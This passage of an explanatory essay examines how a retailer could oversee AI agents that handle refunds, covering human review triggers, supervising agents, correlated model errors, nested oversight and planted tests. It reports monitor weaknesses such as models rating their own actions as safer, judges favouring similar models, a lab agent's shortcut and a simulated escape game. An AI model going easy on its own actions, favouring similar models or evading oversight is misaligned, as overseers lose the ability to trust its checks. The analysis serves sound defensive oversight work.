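The result depends mostly on its assumptions. The simplest way to satisfy them is to give both sides the same reward, so that whatever helps one obviously helps the other. Overman and Bayati also consider rewards that differ slightly. If each side's private reward can add or subtract up to $\kappa$ at each step, the human's value can fall by as much as $4\kappa/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the weight on the next step's reward compared with the current one. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, that is 400 times $\kappa$, so a small difference between the agent's reward and the retailer's aims could lead to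 a large loss.

In their first experiment, an agent had learned an efficient route across a grid before the researchers placed lava on it. The simulated human knew which moves were immediately dangerous but not where the goal was, and could only substitute a random safe move. Both sides lost 50 points if the agent entered lava, while asking and overseeing each carried a penalty of 0.1. Ignoring later steps, asking was worthwhile if the chance of lava exceeded 0.4%, the threshold the cost rule gives for a perfect reviewer. During training, violations fell from about 15% to zero, and the agent still reached the goal. The two sides ended up asking and overseeing 28.2% of the time. At that rate, the retailer's staff would review 2,820 actions a day, though its refunds are surely less risky than the moves in this experiment.

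The second experiment used 144 scenarios in which an AI assistant had incomplete instructions. In one, a user asked it to place a first trade on a cryptocurrency exchange without saying what to buy or how much. Overman and Bayati trained two copies of a language model, one as the agent and one as the "human", on 114 scenarios and tested them on the other 30. Across ten runs, the agent asked at 99.4% of risky points and 3.9% of safe ones.

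Those results are impressive, but they are weak evidence about human reviewers. The "human" was a language model that couldn't get tired, and Overman and Bayati leave tests with real people to future work. The simulation also guaranteed a safe next step whenever the agent asked and the "human" oversaw, so $d$ was effectively 100%. Someone had already marked the risky points and set a penalty for each. The retailer would need settled norms and known losses to do the same. A real agent could learn only from mistakes that somebody noticed, so it might never learn to ask about the misdirected refunds that everyone missed.

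The retailer should let its agents ask questions, but it also needs triggers that they don't control. Its payment system could flag for human review any refund above £400 to a new card, or any second refund on the same order. Customer complaints are a weaker trigger because they mostly reveal false alarms, where a customer is wrongly denied a refund. A stranger who wrongly receives one probably won't complain.

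### Widen an agent's authority in steps

Companies that use Claude Code give agents different amounts of freedom for different work. Before auto mode existed, according to Anthropic, an engineer at Nuro built a tool that automatically approved the routine 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person on Slack. At Gusto, an engineer checks each action by hand when a session can change live infrastructure. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic chose these customers for publicity, so they may not be typical.

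All three require human sign-off for actions that affect other people or live systems. The retailer can't copy the rule about messages, because its agent writes to customers all day. It could let the agent send standard refund confirmations but hold any message that admits fault or promises money outside the refund policy.

In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) propose "justified delegation", under which an organisation gives an agent more scope only when evidence supports it. The evidence should show that the agent's authority is limited, that someone can detect failures and recover from them safely, and that human control is effective. They call this a heuristic and give no numbers. In the systems they reviewed, the evidence that agents could do more things was stronger than the evidence that anyone could verify or correct the results.

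For the retailer, this might mean letting the supervising agent decide refunds up to £20, then £50, then £200. To be fairly confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the agent's approvals are bad, the retailer would need to check about 3,000 of them carefully and find no bad ones. It should start counting again at each new limit, because larger refunds attract different fraud. It should also be able to restore the old limit immediately after a serious miss or a change of model.

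### What businesses report

Surveys suggest that companies are adopting agents faster than they are working out how to control them. The main surveys come from consultancies that sell advice on AI, and they rely on managers' accounts of their own organisations.

Deloitte's *The State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026) surveyed 3,235 senior leaders, half of them from IT, in 24 countries in August and September 2025. 23% of respondents said their companies used AI agents at least moderately, and 74% expected to within two years. Only 21% reported a mature model for governing autonomous agents. Deloitte advises companies to define which decisions agents can make alone and which need human approval, but reporting a mature model doesn't show that a company has done this well.

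Deloitte later surveyed 501 leaders in the United States between April and June 2026, all at organisations that were at least piloting agents. In its report, *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026), 61% expected most of the agents in use to be generally autonomous within four years, with humans overseeing them. Yet 70% didn't feel they could trust and govern agents. Many of these leaders therefore seem to be counting on oversight they don't yet have.

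McKinsey found similar growth at large companies. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026. Among those at organisations with annual revenue of at least $1 billion, 40% said their organisations were scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%.

McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), a separate survey of about 500 organisations, found that only about 30% had reached the third of four maturity levels for controls on agents. Organisations that had put someone clearly in charge of responsible AI averaged 2.6 for overall maturity, compared with 1.8 for those that had not. This comparison may be partly circular, because governance counts towards the maturity score. None of these surveys reports how often the people who oversee agents catch a bad action, which a business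 most needs to know before deciding what to send them.

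## Supervise the supervising agent

This division of decisions assumes that the supervising agent will still miss only about 11% of unacceptable actions months after its trial. That rate could rise if the vendor updates the model, fraudsters change their methods, or the retailer starts selling gift cards. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that a monitor calibrated last quarter can change which cases reach people even though its interface stays the same. The supervising agent therefore needs supervision. But whatever supervises it can also fail and so seems to need its own supervisor, which would create an endless *regress* of supervision.

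The supervising agent's own figures can't show whether it works. If it correctly blocks nine actions a day, there may have been 10 that it should have blocked, or 90. Buechel and Muehlheusser describe the same problem in *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?*, where a division head reports few breaches of a company's code of conduct. That may mean the staff are behaving well or that the division head is hardly checking.

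Asking the agent about its weaknesses doesn't solve this either. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) proves that if two cases look identical to an agent, its separate reports on them can't show that they differ. For example, an agent that isn't told which card paid for an order can't discover by reflection that it is failing to catch refunds sent to the wrong card. The result is close to a truism, but it means that whatever checks the agent must be able to see something the agent can't.

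### Answers from economics

In 1972, the economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz asked who would monitor the monitor in a firm whose workers might shirk. They proposed making the monitor the owner, who keeps the money left after paying everyone else and so earns less if the work is poor. This may suit a small shop, but the retailer's owners can't watch 10,000 actions a day.

Leonid Hurwicz proposed arranging monitors in a circle in his 2007 Nobel lecture, "But Who Will Guard the Guardians?" As Strulovici (2021) explains in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, B monitors A, C monitors B's monitoring, and A monitors C's. Everyone is monitored, but each person has some indirect power over their own monitor, so the three could easily agree to overlook one another's failures.

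Strulovici also studies a chain in which each monitor investigates the one before. A monitor who discovers wrongdoing can report it for a reward or hide it for a bribe. To prevent bribery, the reward must be at least as large as the fine the wrongdoer would pay to avoid. But a large reward tempts the monitor to invent accusations, so the fine for doing that must be large too, and the next monitor's reward must be larger still. If $R_n$ is the reward at level $n$, then beyond some point in the chain:

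$$R_{n+1} \ge \frac{R_n}{1-(1-\lambda)\,c/\bar R}$$

Here $c$ is the cost of an investigation, $\lambda$ is the chance that it uncovers wrongdoing, and $\bar R$ is the largest reward anyone can afford. If an investigation costs a tenth of $\bar R$ and succeeds half the time, each reward must be about 5% larger than the last. The rewards eventually exceed any budget. Monitors can foresee this, so truthful investigation fails at every level. The result assumes that monitors have no ethical motives and that neighbours in the chain can always make a corrupt deal. Strulovici concludes that institutions depend partly on ethical behaviour.

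*But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2012) offers a way to avoid the chain of monitors. An earlier version (Rahman, 2010) gives the example of Ann, a restaurant owner who employs Bob to compare the till with the night's bills. Bob can skip the count if she pays him a flat wage, or report a mismatch every night if she pays a bonus for finding one. Ann therefore sometimes takes money from the till in secret. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he doesn't.

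Suppose Bob values the effort of counting the till at £1 and Ann takes money one night in ten. Under the payments in Rahman's model, Bob would earn £1.11 for correctly reporting no mismatch and £10 for correctly reporting one. If he counts, he earns an average of £2 a night, or £1 after subtracting his effort. If he skips the count and always gives the same answer, he also averages £1. Slightly higher payments for correct answers would make counting worthwhile. The reward for finding a mismatch must rise as tests become rarer, so if Ann took money only one night in a thousand, she would have to pay Bob £1,000 for each one he found.

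Rahman also has an answer to the regress. Bob might find a shortcut, but a secret test can expose any shortcut that changes his reports. If his reports never change, he still detects everything that a full count would, so Ann has no reason to object. The scheme depends on secrecy, because Bob could collect his pay without counting if the person who arranged the missing money told him about it.

### What carries over to software

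Nobody pays the supervising agent, and it has no reason to save effort or take bribes. It makes mistakes because it lacks facts or misjudges them. The retailer therefore mostly faces a measurement problem rather than the economists' incentive problem.

Ann's method still works because she knows the right answer before Bob reports. The retailer can do the same by planting tests for the supervising agent, as it does for its human reviewers.

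Pay still matters to the vendor, so the retailer could link part of the vendor's fee to results on planted tests that the vendor has never seen. Those tests would again have to include some acceptable refunds, or an agent that blocked every refund would earn the full fee.

Collusion has a rough counterpart too. Two AI models can let through the same bad refund without communicating, simply because they make similar mistakes.

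### What another supervising agent adds

The retailer could have another supervising agent check every action that the existing one allows. If the two agents have miss rates $m_1$ and $m_2$, and the correlation between their misses is $\rho$, the chance that both miss a bad action is:

$$m_1m_2+\rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}$$

If both miss 11% and their misses are independent (correlation $\rho$ = 0), they jointly miss 0.11 × 0.11 = 1.2%. If $\rho$ is 0.5, they jointly miss 1.2% + 0.5 × 0.11 × 0.89 = 6.1%, five times as many.

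Another agent also adds false alarms, because either one can now block an action. If each has a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, and their false alarms are correlated to the same degree as their misses, the retailer's day looks like this:

| Reviewers | Miss rate | Bad actions let through | Good actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 11% | 1.1 | 40 |
| Two agents, correlation 0.5 | 6.1% | 0.6 | 60 |
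| Two agents, independent | 1.2% | 0.1 | 80 |

If checking each false alarm takes a person five minutes and costs £1, the extra agent adds about £41 in checking costs for each additional bad action it stops. This cost is the same at either correlation, because similar agents add fewer catches but also fewer false alarms. A second agent would barely pay for itself on £60 refunds, even before the retailer counts the cost of running it.

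### Models make similar mistakes

A correlation of 0.5 is realistic for leading models, at least when they judge text. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked AI judges to pick the better of two answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time on 400 pairs. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56 (plausible range 0.42 to 0.68), and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, they were right 71% of the time on average, and the correlation was 0.60.

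Buying from different companies may not help much. Across the six leading models in the study, errors were about as correlated between models from different companies (0.42) as among three Gemini models from Google (0.40). The correlation between a leading model and a small, openly available one was only 0.07.

A weaker but different reviewer can therefore add more than a strong, similar one. If a judge that errs 8% of the time is paired with a similar judge, and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, both are wrong in about 4.8% of cases. If it is paired with a small model that errs 34% of the time, and the correlation is 0.07, both are wrong in about 3.6%. However, a small model that wrongly blocked a third of good actions would give the retailer more than 3,000 false alarms a day. It might be useful for checking a few large refunds, but not every action.

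Adding more judges soon stops helping. Statisticians estimate how many independent votes a panel is worth from the number of judges, $k$, and the average correlation between their errors, $\rho$:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families as judges of whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The judges' errors had a correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges at that correlation could never raise the number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member.

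Kohli counted a judge as wrong when it disagreed with the majority of 100 people, and deliberately included many items on which people were divided. Some of the shared "errors" may therefore be reasonable readings that most people did not choose. The retailer's late returns would be similarly ambiguous, but a refund to a stranger's account would be a clear error.

Earlier studies suggest that the problem grows as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined how 349 models answered 12,032 multiple-choice questions and how a second set of 71 models answered 14,042. When two models in the second set were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike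 and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend among 130 models.

The formula for two supervising agents should reflect whether they fail on the same refunds, so the 60% figure doesn't belong in it. A multiple-choice question has several wrong answers, one of which may be especially tempting, whereas an agent reviewing a bad refund can be wrong only by allowing it.

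Goel and colleagues also found that AI judges favour models that resemble them. Nine judges marked the answers of 39 models as right or wrong without seeing the correct answers. A large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as right and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test, 51% to 41%. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to it, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. They could not show that similarity caused the higher marks, but the pattern is a reason to use different models for the working agent and its supervisor.

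A supervising agent can judge less reliably when it shares a conversation with the working agent. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked ten models to rate actions either in a new conversation or in the one where the action had been taken. Two of the study's four authors work at Anthropic. Models rated the same action as safer or more correct when the conversation made it look like their own, and in one setting they were five times as likely to approve code that followed a hostile instruction. Merely telling a model that it had written the code had little effect. The retailer should therefore give the supervising agent each refund in a new conversation, as a case to judge.

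If the retailer does use several reviewers, it shouldn't let the majority decide. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model (90.5%). At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the vote sometimes overruled a correct minority. The retailer could instead let one objection stop a large refund until a person looks at it, and accept the extra false alarms.

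### Chains of supervisors

Researchers who worry about AI systems more capable than people have considered a different arrangement called *nested oversight*, in which a trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted supervisor of a stronger one still. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often this would work.

They treat supervision as a game between a guard and an opponent that tries to defeat it, and they rate both with Elo scores, the system chess players use. If the guard's score is $E_G$ and the opponent's is $E_H$, the guard wins with probability:

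$$p=\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}$$

A chain of supervising agents works only if the supervisor succeeds at every step, so Engels and colleagues multiply the probabilities of success. If each of five steps succeeds 90% of the time, all five succeed only 59% of the time. A panel of reviewers, by contrast, works if any one reviewer catches the problem.

Adding a step to a chain of supervising models helps only if supervising is easier than escaping supervision, and even then only up to a point. Suppose the final opponent is 400 points above the first guard in general ability. If guard and opponent are evenly matched at equal ability, a single step succeeds 9% of the time. Adding a model halfway between them lowers this to 6%, because two steps must now succeed, each at poor odds. If the task instead favours the guard by 400 points at equal ability, a single step succeeds 50% of the time, two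 steps 58%, and four steps 52%.

Engels and colleagues measured these advantages by having language models play four games. At a gap of 400 points, the best chain succeeded in 51.7% of cases in Debate, where a judge hears two models argue opposite sides. The success rate was 13.5% in Mafia, where players look for a hidden enemy, 10.0% in a search for malicious code, and 9.4% in a simulated escape.

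These figures depend on strong assumptions. Skill at each game must rise linearly with general ability over the relevant range, and the steps must be independent, which is doubtful if the models share blind spots. Success must make the stronger model fully trustworthy, and the opponent must always try to win. The retailer's agents, however, mostly make honest mistakes, and supervising them is often easier than doing their work, since checking which card paid for an order is simpler than dealing with an angry customer. The retailer therefore can't learn much about its own agents from the success rates, but the warning about long chains still applies.

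### Limit what the supervising agent can do

A supervising agent can also cause harm directly. If it wrongly blocks every refund on a Saturday, thousands of customers go unpaid. Gartner's Market Guide therefore recommends controls on guardian agents themselves, to "ensure guardians themselves remain bounded and auditable", according to *Guardian Agent Metagovernance (Guards for the Guardians)*, an unsigned wiki page that quotes it. The page lists five:

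- give the guardian its own identity and only the access it needs
- filter what goes into and comes out of it, since hostile text can mislead it too
- restrict it to approved operations, with rate limits and a way to undo its actions
- watch for unusual behaviour, such as a sudden rise in blocks
- keep a log that nobody can alter.

According to the wiki page, a guardian should also never log in as the user it supervises, because the records would not show which of them did what. The retailer could also set a rate limit, so that if the agent blocks more than 100 refunds in an hour, the system holds further refunds and alerts a manager.

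These controls limit damage and preserve evidence, but they don't measure the miss rate. A steady number of blocks can mean very good or very poor supervision, as the example of nine blocks a day shows.

### Audits and planted tests

The most obvious way to find misses is to audit a random sample of the actions the supervising agent allowed. With an 11% miss rate, about 1.1 of the 9,951 actions allowed each day are bad. A sample of 300 a day will include a bad one about every 30 days. At five minutes each, the audits take 25 hours of work a day and cost about £9,000 for each bad action in the sample.

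Even then, the retailer learns very little about the miss rate. After finding one bad action among 9,000 audited, it could plausibly have anywhere from almost none to about six getting through each day, so the miss rate could be below 1% or as high as 40%.

Planted tests measure it much faster because every one is a bad action. If the supervising agent catches 89% of 300 planted tests, the margin of error is:

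$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.89\times0.11}{300}}=0.035$$

The catch rate on actions like these is therefore 89%, give or take 3.5 percentage points. People must first confirm that each test action is unacceptable, but the agent can then judge all 300 in minutes. Unlike human reviewers, it won't become tired or more alert because of the extra cases, provided it judges each one separately.

Repeating the tests can reveal whether the supervising agent is getting worse. Suppose the retailer plants 300 new tests a month and decides in advance to act if the agent misses 46 or more. If the miss rate is still 11%, the agent will miss that many by chance in about 1% of months. If the rate has risen to 20%, the next round of tests will reveal the decline about 98% of the time. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* suggests responses including recalibrating the monitor, narrowing what the agents may do, adding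 a fixed check and sending more cases to people. It also recommends recording which version of the monitor made each decision, so that the organisation can trace a decline to an update.

The retailer can draw more of its random audits from the riskiest actions. On the figures assumed earlier, the 1,000 riskiest allowed actions contain 0.9 of the day's 1.1 bad ones. If the retailer drew 250 audits from that group and 50 from the rest, its sample would include a bad action about every four or five days instead of every 30. To estimate the total, it would have to give more weight to any bad action found among the other 8,951. It should keep auditing those, because the risk score may also miss some kinds of bad action.

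### Why planted tests may not resemble real failures

The margin of 3.5 points accounts only for chance, not for the difference between the planted tests and real breaches, which may matter much more. Suppose the supervising agent catches 95% of the kinds of breach the retailer has thought of, but only 20% of the kinds it hasn't. If a fifth of real breaches are of unexpected kinds, the true catch rate is 80%, although the planted tests show 95%.

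The retailer can't plant a fraud that nobody has imagined. Like Anthropic's, its tests may be too easy because they come from mistakes somebody noticed or cases somebody made up.

Khullar and colleagues also found that models went easiest on actions they had just generated themselves. The effect was much weaker or absent when the models rated fixed examples from other models or people. A business that tests its working agent on fixed examples will therefore probably overestimate how well the agent checks its own actions. The risk is smaller for a separate supervising agent that judges each case in a new conversation.

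The retailer could make its tests more realistic by copying shops that hire *mystery shoppers* to pose as customers and evaluate staff, a practice Rahman mentions. A mystery shopper could ask the working agent to send a refund to her brother's card, with a plausible story about a lost wallet. If the working agent agrees, the supervising agent has to judge an action that the working agent generated itself. If the working agent refuses, the retailer learns nothing about the supervising agent, so each useful test takes many attempts.

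Random audits are still necessary because they can find breaches nobody thought to plant. When an audit finds one, the retailer should write several variations of it and add them to the next month's tests.

### Replays, outcomes and stored records

The retailer can check an update to the supervising agent in the same way as a change of policy, by replaying a day's 10,000 past actions through the old and new versions. If the two versions disagree on 60 actions, a person can read all 60 in five hours. This shows what the update changed and takes little staff time, but it won't reveal bad actions that both versions allow.

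Outcome records depend less on anyone's judgement. For example, the finance team can match every refund to the card that paid for the order, and a chargeback (a payment that a bank reverses after a dispute) may reveal fraud. But these records arrive late and show only losses that somebody noticed or a system could detect. A formal checker, such as the solver that compared a hotel booking with a flight's arrival date, is also likely to make different mistakes from a language model, though people can still write the wrong rule.

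Stored records are useful when the rules change. Suppose the retailer decides in November that no agent may email an address the customer hasn't mentioned, and wants to know how often agents have done this since June. It could check the records, but rereading six months of them for every new rule would be expensive.

*Write Once, Check Many* (Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues, 2026) proposes having a model summarise each record once, without knowing which rules will come later. Another model then checks each new rule against the summary. The researchers tested this on 900 agent records, including some from airline and retail customer service. For eight rules on one set of long records, the method used about a fifth as much text processing as rereading the records for each rule.

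The summaries did at least as well as rereading by the same small model in all eight groups of rules, and clearly better in four. But on rules that combined several facts, a record that broke the rule scored as more suspicious than one that followed it about 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Such scores can help a person choose which records to read first, but they can't show that no breaches occurred.

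The summaries also omitted evidence from long outputs and message contents, so the retailer should keep the originals. For a rule such as "no order may receive two refunds", an ordinary database query would be cheaper and more reliable than either model.

Each method has a different weakness:

| Check | What it can find | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random audit | Unexpected kinds of breach | Slow when breaches are rare |
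| Planted tests | Miss rate on known breaches, and changes in it | Can't cover breaches nobody has imagined |
| Replay of past cases | Decisions that an update changes | Misses that both versions share |
| Outcome records | Losses that somebody noticed | Late and incomplete |
| Different model or formal checker | Cases where the reviewers disagree | Shared errors or a wrong rule |
| Compliance audit of stored records | Past breaches of a new rule | Facts missing from the record |

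### Where the regress can stop

Each further level of checking can take less work than the one before. The supervising agent judges actions all day, the retailer checks it with planted tests once a month, and somebody might review the tests once a year. The potential losses usually shrink too. If the agent's miss rate rose from 11% to 20% and nobody noticed for a month, about 27 more bad actions would get through. At £60 each, they would cost the retailer about £1,600, which would justify a monthly test but not a team of auditors to check the testers. This reasoning fails for an action that could ruin the business, so a named manager still approves the deletion of customer records.

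That makes a chain of supervising agents practical, but it doesn't determine who should be at the end. The wiki page on guardian agents proposes a small guardian with a very narrow role, which people audit on a fixed schedule. The main reason to end with a person is that every miss rate depends on someone's decision about what counts as a bad action, and the retailer's managers have the right to make that decision.

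Another AI model would also be an unreliable source of those answers. Suppose an AI auditor labels the retailer's actions, that it and the supervising agent each miss 11% of bad ones, and that their misses have a correlation of 0.5. The auditor would overlook more than half of the supervising agent's misses, so it would report the agent's miss rate as about 5.5%, half the true figure. Kim and colleagues found a similar effect when they used one model's answers to mark those of other models. The marking model overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company.

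People's errors may overlap less than models' errors do. By Kohli's measure, human annotators were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, while the nine models were equivalent to between 2.2 and 2.5 on the same tasks. This comparison favours people somewhat, because Kohli judged answers against the majority human answer.

People missed 86% of dangerous commands in Anthropic's study, so they seem poorly suited to checking a reviewer that missed only 11%. If the retailer's auditors missed the same share, random audits would find a bad action about once every seven months instead of once a month.

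But auditing differs from live approval. Unlike Anthropic's testers, an auditor has no other task to finish, and no customer is waiting for her decision. She can look up the payment record, read the whole conversation, ask a colleague and come back to the case the next day. She also needs to judge only a small sample of actions, and if she audits 20 a day, she can spend 15 minutes on each.

The evidence for this reply is encouraging but indirect. In the two independent experiments, where reviewing was the whole task, people caught far more than Anthropic's testers did. Volunteers who saw more facts and took longer also approved fewer unsafe requests, and the biology laboratory found its agent's shortcut only when it reviewed the work afterwards. But no study described here had the same people approve actions live and also audit them later. Extra time also doesn't guarantee that reviewers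 will find every problem, since careful reviewers missed hidden defects in some experiments.

The retailer can test the reply on its own auditors. If one in ten of the cases they sample is a planted test, an auditor who reads 20 cases a day will see about 40 tests a month. If she catches 36, she is probably good enough to check the supervising agent. If she catches 6, the retailer should change what she sees or how she works before it relies on her findings.

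The person who prepares those tests knows the right answers because she planted the breaches, so for those cases the chain of supervision can end with her. She should gain nothing from a good result, since a manager whose bonus depends on fast refunds might plant easy tests without meaning to. She also has to keep the tests secret from the auditors and the vendor, or a high score will show only that they knew which cases to look for.
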